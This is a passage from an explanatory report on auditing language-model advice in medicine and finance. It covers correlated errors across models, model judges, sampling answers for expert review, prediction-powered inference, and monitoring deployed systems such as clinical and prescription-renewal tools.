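| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer, given that both models are wrong | All pairs of 71 models | Four options | 60% |
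| Spiro | Correlation of forecast errors | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Probability | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Tan and colleagues | Same error made consistently by the second model, given a self-consistent error by the first | Qwen2.5-14B, then Llama 3.1 70B | Short free text | 9.6% |

The 60% leaves out every question that the second model gets right, while the 9.6% includes them. Suppose the second model is wrong on 30% of the questions where the first makes a self-consistent error. It gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those, and repeats that answer in every sample for half of the matches. The overlap is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, so both figures could be true of the same two models.

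The overlap may also be low because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B. Two models are also less likely to give the same wrong answer in free text, which allows many different ones. The forecasting figure isn't a share of matching errors and can't be converted into one without further assumptions.

An auditor of medical or financial advice shouldn't count on an overlap as low as 9.6%. Much of the advice answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs are safe together. The auditor will also often compare two models of similar ability, which may share more errors, as in the Vanguard study. In Ding's exploratory check, confident errors also often recurred across providers.

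### When a second model is worth its cost

A second model can expose many of the first model's errors even when the two models' errors are highly correlated. Suppose each model gets 10% of 2,000 questions wrong, and they give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of r, the second model is also wrong on a fraction 0.1 + 0.9r of the questions the first gets wrong.

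| Correlation | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | First model's errors exposed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 188 of 200 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 92 | 55 | 145 of 200 | 108 |
| 0.75 | 155 | 93 | 107 of 200 | 45 |

A false alarm is a question that only the second model gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.75, someone who reviews the 152 disagreements will find more than half of the first model's errors. But on yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so disagreements would reveal only 45 of the 200 errors.

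Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared a majority vote among one model's answers with selection by a panel of four models from different developers. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers to each problem. On 30 competition maths problems, the majority vote was right 36.7% of the time and the panel's choice 56.7%, the most that any method of choosing among those candidates could have achieved. On graduate-level science questions, the panel raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance.

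Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, since comparing the models could not reveal those errors. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 3% of the science questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options. Liu attributes the high figure to the ten-option format, but more options should make accidental matches rarer. Common misconceptions seem a more likely cause, as do faulty answer keys, since Bradley's seven questions came from the same test.

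A second model is worth using when a question has many possible wrong answers, the two models come from different families, and someone can resolve their disagreements. It is especially useful when the first model's samples all agree, because more samples from the first model would add almost nothing. It adds little when the advice is a yes or no and a misconception is widespread.

A cheaper version doesn't require the second model to write anything. It only reads the first model's answer, and the auditor calculates how surprising each token was to it:

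surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability the second model gave token t. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports an average AUROC of 0.73 for this score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be larger, but on TriviaQA the first model's own token probabilities sometimes worked better.

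The method needs token probabilities only from the second model, so an auditor can use an open-weight model to check a closed one. But the study used small models of at most 8 billion parameters. In a long piece of advice, unusual wording could raise the score as much as an error does.

### Models as judges

A judge is a model that reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is right. Judges can grade free text and cost much less than experts. But without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it may make the same error it should detect.

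Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this mainly on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, each of which took about an hour to create and verify. Six models answered these questions and 40 others on maths and reasoning, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models, all since superseded, then acted as judges. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

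κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows three of the judges, grading one answer at a time:

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Same, with its own answer as reference | Same, with an expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
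| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The greater difficulty of those questions can't fully explain this, because agreement rose sharply on the same questions once the judges had an expert's answer. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o could without one.

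The reference has to be correct, but a model can write it if people check it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average κ was 0.69 with expert-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. The check matters because models often write poor references. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

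A model judge can still make errors when it has a good reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answers to legal questions accepted about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right, often for lacking detail. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) adds that judges tend to reject correct answers that the references omit.

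A biased judge can also distort comparisons between models. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors shared with the judge counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because right answers counted as wrong when the judge's own answer was wrong. Before relying on a judge, an auditor should use expert-graded answers to measure its errors separately for each model it will assess.

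Even experts disagree about advice that involves preferences. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared how an LLM judge and experts chose the better of two answers. In dietetics, the judge agreed with the experts 64% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 75% of the time. In mental health, the figures were 60% and 72%.

### Models that review their own advice

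Some systems ask a model to check its own answer before the user sees it, which is the least independent kind of judging. In Liu's test on competition problems, letting a model score its own candidate answers gave 30.0% accuracy, worse than a simple majority vote. Krumdick and colleagues found that model judges accepted their own bad answers more often than those of other models.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, the study mentioned earlier, linked greater consistency to more mistakes confirmed by clinicians. It was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 and tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Each model produced something that had to meet a condition, then judged whether the result met it. For example, it rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to solve it. The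 consistency score was the share of tests in which the two steps agreed, adjusted for chance.

The researchers then measured how often each model reproduced the medical mistakes, across 440 combinations of model and medical concept. At the same accuracy on medical exam questions, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only ten models (p = 0.036 after allowing for similarities within each model and concept). The pattern also disappeared within individual models, so a model's consistency on a concept didn't predict whether it would make mistakes on that concept. Much of the association came from one test, in which a model gave a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then had to judge it. A model that readily approves its own work would score as consistent on many of the tests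 and might also miss an omitted safety warning. The study gives good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own advice as a safety check, though it doesn't establish that consistency causes mistakes.

### Calculators, tables and databases

Outside sources can expose errors that every model shares. A current tax table, for example, would reveal the outdated tax-free allowance described earlier.

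Many answers contain both a rule and a calculation, and the auditor should check them separately. One of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions concerns telephones leased for two years from 1 April 2023, with payments of $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The reference answer spreads the cost evenly:

annual expense = (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 = $10,500

expense for 2023 = 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

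A calculator can confirm these figures, but not whether the company may spread the cost this way. The accounting standard IFRS 16 allows this only under an exemption for short or low-value leases. A model that applied the exemption to an expensive building could get the arithmetic right and still give the wrong answer.

Once the auditor has a reference value, software can often check answers against it without using a model. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compared fixed rules with a model judge on answers that were numbers, dates, sets or names. The rules marked 46.8% of the answers correct and the judge 47.3%, and the two rates differed by less than one percentage point for every answer type. The rules have to handle units and alternative names, or they will reject "0.5 g" when the reference is "500 mg".

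Rule-based checks also depend on correct inputs. If a dose is 15 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 18 kg needs 270 mg, but entering the weight in pounds, as 40, gives 600 mg. A search for a drug's brand name may find no interactions because the database lists the drug only under its generic name. The auditor should therefore record "not found" separately from "no interaction".

### Outdated, incomplete and misread sources

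For questions that a table can't answer, a system can retrieve a guideline or rule and have a model compare the advice with it. This only works if the document is current and the model reads it correctly.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice when an answer cites a document that has been replaced. The tests used 48 internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and summary of both versions and, in some tests, a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

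The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record, even though it still had the evidence of a newer version. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't solve the problem. When the record came with a warning that it was incomplete, or was presented as an unverified note, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had started to miss. But these changes also brought back false alarms about older standards that were still valid. Newer models have since replaced the Gemini, GPT and Claude versions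 tested, and technical standards differ from clinical guidelines. Still, missing entries could cause the same problem in a list of withdrawn drugs or amended tax rules.

Old documents sometimes need to stay in the reference library. A question about last year's tax return needs last year's rules, and Shah and colleagues cite research in which searches of a library with only current laws returned the wrong version. They also cite a study in which models tried to write the updated text of a law from its amendments. The models' text matched the official text exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. A reference document that a model has updated therefore needs checking too.

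Even when given the right document, a model may leave out a condition or misstate how strong a recommendation is, as Zeng and colleagues found with revised medical guidelines. It is safer to have the model quote the passage it relies on, to check with software that the quotation appears in the source, and to have a person read the passage when the advice depends on an exception.

An auditor can test the whole checking system by adapting Shah and colleagues' design. The auditor picks a rule that changed on a known date and submits the old answer twice, once for a date before the change and once for a date after it. The system should accept the first and reject the second. If it accepts both, it is missing the change. If it rejects both, it is probably rejecting all older sources without comparing the dates.

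## Sampling answers for expert review and monitoring error rates over time

Calculators, databases and guidelines can't settle every question, so experts have to judge some of the advice. They don't have time to read all of it, but if they review only the answers on which the model's samples disagree, they will never see a self-consistent error.

### Sampling from both groups

Suppose a financial assistant has given 10,000 answers, with errors in the same proportions as in the Vanguard study:

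| Agreement | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,970 | 523 | 5.8% |
| Low | 1,030 | 346 | 33.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 869 | 8.7% |

Experts who review all 1,030 low-agreement answers find 346 errors, or 40% of the total. They miss the other 523, which are in the high-agreement answers, and their review gives them no way to tell that those errors exist.

A random 300 of the high-agreement answers should include about 17 errors. The 95% interval for the error rate p, from n reviews, is roughly

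p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 5.8% plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, or between about 285 and 760 errors in the whole group. That is a wide range, but it shows that the answers the filter approved contain hundreds of errors. The Vanguard researchers, Zhang and colleagues, recommend making such an estimate on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field.

To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its size:

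overall rate = Σₕ (Nₕ / N) × rateₕ = 0.103 × 33.6% + 0.897 × 5.8% = 8.7%

Here Nₕ is the number of answers in group h, and N is the total. Dividing the errors found by the answers reviewed would give 363 / 1,330, or 27%, but that figure overrepresents low-agreement answers, because the experts read all of them and only a few of the others.

The best way to divide the reviews depends on their purpose. The table compares two ways to spend 1,330 reviews:

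| Design | Errors found | Interval, high-agreement rate | Interval, overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,030 low, 300 high | about 363 | ± 2.7 points | ± 2.4 points |
| In proportion: 137 low, 1,193 high | about 116 | ± 1.3 points | ± 1.4 points |

The first design finds three times as many errors to correct, while the second measures the error rate more precisely. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared such designs on data that people had already rated in full, and they recommend starting with the proportional design. Giving some groups more than their share sometimes helped, but it could also increase the estimation error when scores were confident but human ratings varied. High agreement between a model's samples is a confident score of this kind, so it carries the same risk.

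A team usually needs both to correct errors and to measure how often they occur. It makes sense to review a minimum number of high-agreement answers each month, even when the low-agreement queue gets long. Reviewers find more errors in low-agreement answers, so a team that judges its work by errors found will be tempted to stop reviewing high-agreement ones.

### Rare faults

A sample without errors doesn't prove that there are none. If n random answers are all correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

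1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 reviews without an error, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 90 errors among the 8,970 high-agreement answers.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early safety audit of 100 randomly selected cases. One case had too little documentation to assess, and none of the other 99 responses was unsafe. This is reassuring about common dangers, but the true rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as 3%. Penda's clinics have about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate the tool would give 12,000 unsafe responses a year if it ran once at each visit.

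The same reasoning gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once. If the fault affects a share f of answers, the number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f):

| Share of answers with the fault | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

With only 300 reviews, the chance of missing a fault that affects 1 answer in 200 is 22%.

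Finding such faults by random sampling takes many reviews and is often unnecessary. Suppose a fault affects half of all answers about one drug, and 1% of answers concern that drug. The fault then affects 1 answer in 200 overall, so it would take about 600 random reviews to have a 95% chance of finding it. Reviewing five answers about that drug would give a 97% chance.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) builds on the observation that models' failures follow systematic patterns. Its method uses a small number of answers to identify the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, then samples more of those questions. The method became more efficient as the researchers took a majority vote over more samples, because voting concentrated the remaining failures. This makes it promising for finding errors that a model repeats across samples, although someone still has to recognise each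 failure.

Targeted sampling doesn't always produce enough cases. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), software looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, and people checked its findings. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark because a purely random sample would have contained few real flaws. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed flaws, and their estimates of how many the software caught had wide intervals.

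### Weighting by possible harm

A wrong dose matters more than a wrong clinic opening time. Suppose 970 of 8,970 high-agreement medical answers concern doses or drug interactions, and the auditor counts an error there as ten times as harmful as one elsewhere. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

number of answers × harm per error × √(p(1 − p))

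If the error rates are about equal, the last term cancels out. The dose and interaction answers then have a weight of 9,700 and the other group has a weight of 8,000, so the dose and interaction answers should get 164 of the 300 reviews. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 32 dose and interaction answers.

The auditor must undo this weighting when reporting the ordinary error rate. Suppose the experts find 16 errors among the 164 dose and interaction answers and 7 among the other 136. The raw rate is 23 / 300, or 7.7%. The estimate for all high-agreement answers is

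(970 × 16/164 + 8,000 × 7/136) / 8,970 = 5.6%

Harm scores are partly a matter of judgement. The auditor should set them before the review, preferably with clinicians or financial advisers, and check whether other reasonable scores would change the priorities much.

### Grouping errors by topic

A repeated error usually has a cause that affects other answers too, so it helps to sort the errors in a sample by topic. Suppose 6 of the 17 errors in the high-agreement sample concern pension withdrawals, which make up 4% of the answers. If errors were unrelated to topic, we would expect fewer than one of the 17 to concern pension withdrawals, and six or more would do so in about one in 29,000 samples. The cluster is less surprising because the auditor chose the topic after seeing the errors, but even with 25 topics, the chance of a cluster this large in any topic is below one in a thousand. The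 next step is to review all of the roughly 360 high-agreement answers about pension withdrawals and look for an outdated rule or a missing document.

It can also be useful to group errors by features other than topic. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about hospital patients' records. It sorted the questions by topic, by how far back the evidence lay, and by whether the answer required combining information from several visits. The need to combine information made the most difference, lowering the share of relevant facts that the models reported by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on how they searched the records. An auditor who sorted those errors only by disease might have missed this.

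### Expert labelling

Expert reviewers need written criteria, or each will apply their own standard. In a larger study of Penda's tool, which by then ran on GPT-4o (since superseded), 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Three physician investigators agreed on an example for every score. Reviewers also chose from a list of specific faults, such as an overly broad diagnosis or a missing follow-up plan, which makes errors easier to group later.

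The criteria should cover omissions as well as false statements. Cahoon and colleagues found that patients' records supported 99.2% of the facts in a sample of answers, but even the best model left out about a quarter of the facts in the reference answers. A reviewer who checks only the statements in an answer would approve many incomplete answers.

The measured error rate also depends on how strict the criteria are. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), Britain's Government Digital Service reports 90% accuracy for an assistant that answers questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas. Its assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published government content, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. A more lenient rule would produce a higher accuracy rate for the same answers.

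Reviewers should not see how often the samples agreed or the model's stated confidence, since either could make them read less carefully. Mixing high- and low-agreement answers in random order helps hide which are which. Reviewers in the Penda study didn't know which clinicians had used the tool, or even that the study was about a tool.

Each answer needs two independent reviewers, because when errors are rare, a reviewer's occasional mistakes can distort the result. Suppose 5.8% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer misses 20% of the wrong answers and rejects 3% of the right ones. That reviewer will reject about 7.5% of all answers, and 38% of those will actually be right. If a second reviewer makes mistakes at the same rates, independently of the first, only about 2% of the answers that both reject will be right.

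In a sample of 300, those two reviewers would both reject about 11 answers and disagree on about 22. The error rate could therefore be from 4% to 11%, depending on how the auditor resolves the disagreements. The reviewers' 93% agreement rate would hide this problem, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.47.

Penda's physicians agreed even less often, despite the shared examples and training. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their kappa for whether an error was present ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the category. A single reviewer's verdict on one case is therefore weak evidence, though averages over thousands of visits can still be informative.

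What to do about a disagreement depends on its cause:

- If one reviewer overlooked a fact, a third can decide. Cahoon and colleagues used a third physician to settle disagreements about whether questions were clinically relevant.
- If the criteria were unclear, the auditor should rewrite them and have both reviewers label the affected answers again.
- If several answers are acceptable, the auditor should accept all of them, or report the case as disputed and give the error rate with disputed cases counted each way.

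The last situation may be common. Cahoon and colleagues examined 100 of their questions and found at least one other valid interpretation for 87. When they scored each response against the reference answer that suited it best, the share of reference facts found rose by 12 percentage points. Part of that increase is automatic, because the highest of several scores can't be lower than the original. But an auditor with only one reference answer may well count some good advice as wrong.

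The auditor should keep the reviewers' original labels as well as the final decision. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether a change in the error rate came from the model or from a different group of reviewers.

### Prediction-powered inference

A model judge can label every answer cheaply, but it may make the same errors it is supposed to find. In the Penda study, GPT-4.1 (since superseded) agreed with physicians about history-taking errors slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. But the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, and by only 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings. A judge can therefore agree with individual experts fairly well and still give a misleading average.

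Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to correct that average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let y be 1 if an expert calls an answer wrong and 0 otherwise, and let g be the judge's label for the same answer. With L answers labelled by both and U labelled only by the judge, the estimated error rate is

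θ = (λ/U) Σⱼ gⱼ + (1/L) Σᵢ (yᵢ − λgᵢ)

The first sum covers the answers that only the judge labelled, and the second covers those that the experts also labelled. The number λ sets the judge's weight. At 0 the judge's labels have no effect, and at 1 the estimate is the judge's rate plus the full correction. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the expert labels alone.

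Suppose experts label 300 of the 8,970 high-agreement answers and find 17 errors. The judge marks 9 of the same 300 as wrong, of which 7 are real errors and 2 are false alarms. It marks 3.5% of the other 8,670 as wrong. With λ = 1, the estimate is

3.5% + (17 − 9)/300 = 6.2%

The judge's own rate was much too low because it missed 10 of the 17 errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for this case, which is equivalent to

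p(1 − p)/U + Var(y − g)/L

where p is the share of answers that the judge marks as wrong. Here the 95% interval is plus or minus 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the expert labels alone. If the judge had found 15 of the 17 errors with the same 2 false alarms, the interval would be plus or minus 1.4 points. The method removes the judge's bias, but it saves little expert time if the judge misses most of the errors.

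Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how much time it can save. Let n* be the number of expert labels needed without a judge, N the number of answers the judge labels, and R² the share of the variation in experts' labels that the judge's labels explain. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of expert labels still needed:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 expert labels are enough. Judging more answers can't reduce this below n*(1 − R²), which is 60. In the example above, R² is about 0.3, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels by at most about 30%.

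The answers that experts label must be a random sample of the group the estimate describes. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because the judge's average in the expert-labelled sample and its average in the rest estimate the same quantity. If experts label only low-agreement answers, the correction will reflect the judge's mistakes on those, which may be quite different from its mistakes on high-agreement answers. Most versions of the method also assume that the sampling plan doesn't depend on earlier results, so an auditor who chooses new cases based on what reviewers find needs one of the newer versions.

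A simpler method, sorting answers into groups by the judge's score before sampling, may work nearly as well. When Liu and colleagues used ten groups and sampled each in proportion to its size, the best correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because sorting had already used most of the information in the scores.

The judge can also change, and a correction calculated for one version may be wrong for the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that hospitals log a deployed judge's decisions, track its version and revalidate it periodically.

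### Fixed and fresh test cases

An error rate describes the system at the time of the review. With older medical software, the main concern was that patients would gradually differ from those in the training data. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that this reasoning does not hold for language models, since many clinical tasks probably fall outside their training data from the start. A model's advice can change abruptly, for example when a provider replaces the model, a developer edits the prompt or someone updates a source document. The advice can also become wrong without changing. If a tax rule changes and the model keeps giving the old answer, accuracy falls even though the samples still all agree.

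A fixed set of test cases can reveal both kinds of problem, provided someone keeps the reference answers current. The auditor runs the set again after every change and compares the results case by case. Suppose the old version gets 450 of 500 cases right and the new one gets 436. If these results are treated as separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.16). But if 24 cases went from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. As with reworded questions, the auditor should sample several answers to each case from each version and compare the most common ones.

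*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's medical centre monitors ChatEHR, which lets language models work with patients' records. For each new automated task, such as identifying patients who may need hospice care, the team builds a set of cases with clinicians' answers. It reruns the set whenever the provider updates or retires the model. The team also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' data, which can reveal a failure in data retrieval that would otherwise look like a fault in the model.

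A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful as developers learn it. A team can adjust a prompt until the system passes all 500 cases without improving its advice on anything else, and published cases can end up in a model's training data. The auditor should add new cases regularly and keep some hidden from the developers. If accuracy rises on the old cases but not on the new ones, the team is probably fitting the system to the old cases.

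Writing fresh cases takes a lot of expert time, so Cahoon and colleagues used a model to generate them from hospital notes. After clinicians had validated the generator once, the team created 1,000 new questions from admissions two years later, without further review. One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, included 70% of the relevant facts in its answers to the new questions and 73% in its answers to the originals, so the difficulty was similar. But in the original validation, clinicians had judged only 92% of the generated answers consistent with the patient's record. An unreviewed set with that many faulty reference answers can't reliably measure the error rate of a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

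### Detecting a change in live answers

Test cases don't cover everything users ask. Stanford's team found them insufficient for ChatEHR's chat window, where clinicians can type any request, and added an automated check of a 10% sample of conversations. The 719 summaries in one sample averaged 2.33 claims each that the patient's record didn't support. User ratings are a poor substitute for sampling because users can't report errors they don't notice. Only about 5% of users rated answers, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive.

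A control chart helps to distinguish a real change from chance. The auditor plots the error rate in each month's sample and investigates if it goes outside

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal rate. For 300 high-agreement answers a month and a normal rate of 5.8%, the upper limit is 9.9%, so the alarm sounds at 30 errors. If the rate doubles, the chart has about an 84% chance of signalling in the first month. If it rises only to 8.3%, the alarm takes about six months on average.

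A cumulative sum chart is better at detecting small, lasting increases. If xₜ is the number of errors in month t, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where k lies between the normal number of errors and the number that would cause concern. Suppose k is 21, the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 10, and four months produce 24, 25, 23 and 26 errors. The totals are 3, 7, 9 and 14, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month although no single month reached 30. For the rise to 8.3%, this chart takes about three months on average. A lower limit would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

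An ordinary significance test isn't suitable for repeated checks, because testing at the 5% level every month for a year gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A sequential test avoids this by updating one likelihood ratio after every review. To detect a doubling of the error rate from 5.8% to 11.6%, the auditor multiplies the ratio by 2 for each error and by 0.884/0.942, or about 0.94, for each correct answer. If the true rate is still 5.8%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. If the rate has doubled, reaching 20 takes roughly 130 reviews.

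The auditor should chart error rates separately for high- and low-agreement answers and also plot the share of answers in each group. If a new version of the model gives samples that agree more often, errors can move into the high-agreement group without changing the overall error rate. A single dangerous answer, such as a fatal dose, requires immediate action, whatever the charts show.

### Reducing reviews as evidence accumulates

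In a Utah pilot, physicians review every AI decision at first and later review only a sample. The company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review each decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5% to 10% of decisions each month.

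Reviews on that scale would reveal common faults but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. If the system later handled 1,000 renewals a month, reviewing 5% of them would give only a 22% chance each month of catching a fault that affects 1 renewal in 200. By then, it would make sense to concentrate reviews on the drugs for which a mistaken renewal is most dangerous.

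Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were also checking a recommendation rather than deciding independently, which may have increased agreement. The state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that Doctronic graded the disagreements by medical risk, from none to minor-to-moderate. These grades are more useful than the agreement rate alone because they indicate how much the disagreements mattered.

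Utah's medical board called for the pilot's suspension. The state declined because, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer apply once physicians stop reviewing every decision in advance.

Developers can also test a system on real cases without showing its output to users, so reviewers can measure its errors before the advice affects anyone. Penda ran its model on the notes of clinicians who didn't yet have access to the tool, and recorded the warnings without showing them to the clinicians.

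### Outcomes that arrive late

The best evidence about advice is what happens to the people who follow it, but these outcomes can take years to appear. They are also hard to interpret, because good investment advice can lose money and many patients recover despite poor treatment.

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit. About 60% of the patients in the study had no recorded response. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 25,000 responses in each group. Penda also investigates staff reports of harm and near misses, and it found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Such reports can reveal serious failures that a random sample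 would miss, but only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the advice.

Patients often go elsewhere for further treatment, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that organisations hold their data separately, which limits monitoring across them. Auditors should therefore also track earlier signs of possible error, such as a pharmacist querying a dose or a tax authority correcting a return. They should record each answer's date, model version, prompt and sources so that they can trace a later outcome to the version that gave the advice.

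### Responding to a confirmed error

Suppose an expert finds that a model told a client with a $4,500 investment gain that no tax was due. The model had applied the old $6,000 allowance from the earlier example instead of the current $3,000. The correction should cover the outdated allowance wherever the model applies it, not just in this answer.

1. **Limit further harm.** Until the fault is fixed, the assistant should send questions about the allowance to a person or withhold an answer.
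2. **Find similar past answers.** The auditor searches the logs for every answer about the allowance since the rule changed. Software can extract the gain from each question and pick out those between $3,000 and $6,000, where the old figure leads to the wrong conclusion. Larger gains need checking too, because the client may have received the wrong amount of tax. Searching only for the original wording would miss many of these.
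3. **Notify the people affected.** Clients who haven't yet filed a return come first, since they can still avoid the mistake. The message should give the correct rule and explain what to do, including how to amend a return already filed.
4. **Correct the cause.** If the assistant retrieved an old document, the team should replace it. If the model relied on its own outdated knowledge, the team can supply the current figure and have software do the calculation.
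5. **Retest.** The new version should answer the original question correctly, along with reworded versions and gains just below and above both $3,000 and $6,000. The team should also run the whole fixed test set, in case the correction caused errors elsewhere.

Correcting the answer to one question may leave the same fault in others. The Government Digital Service explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it can't use fixes for specific queries because its assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages. According to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, tax experts from HMRC, the UK tax authority, have helped score the answers, and the team investigates any inaccurate ones it finds.

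The retest needs enough cases to support a conclusion. If 60 randomly chosen questions about the allowance produce no errors, the error rate on that topic could still be as high as 5%. If 300 produce none, it could be as high as 1%. The fixed test set should then include the original case and a few of its variants, because a later model or prompt could bring the error back.

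## Auditing medical advice

Researchers have audited triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, more closely than any other kind of medical advice. People also use chatbots to help make this decision. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. Before an auditor can count triage errors, someone has to decide what the right advice would have been.

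### Choosing the reference answer

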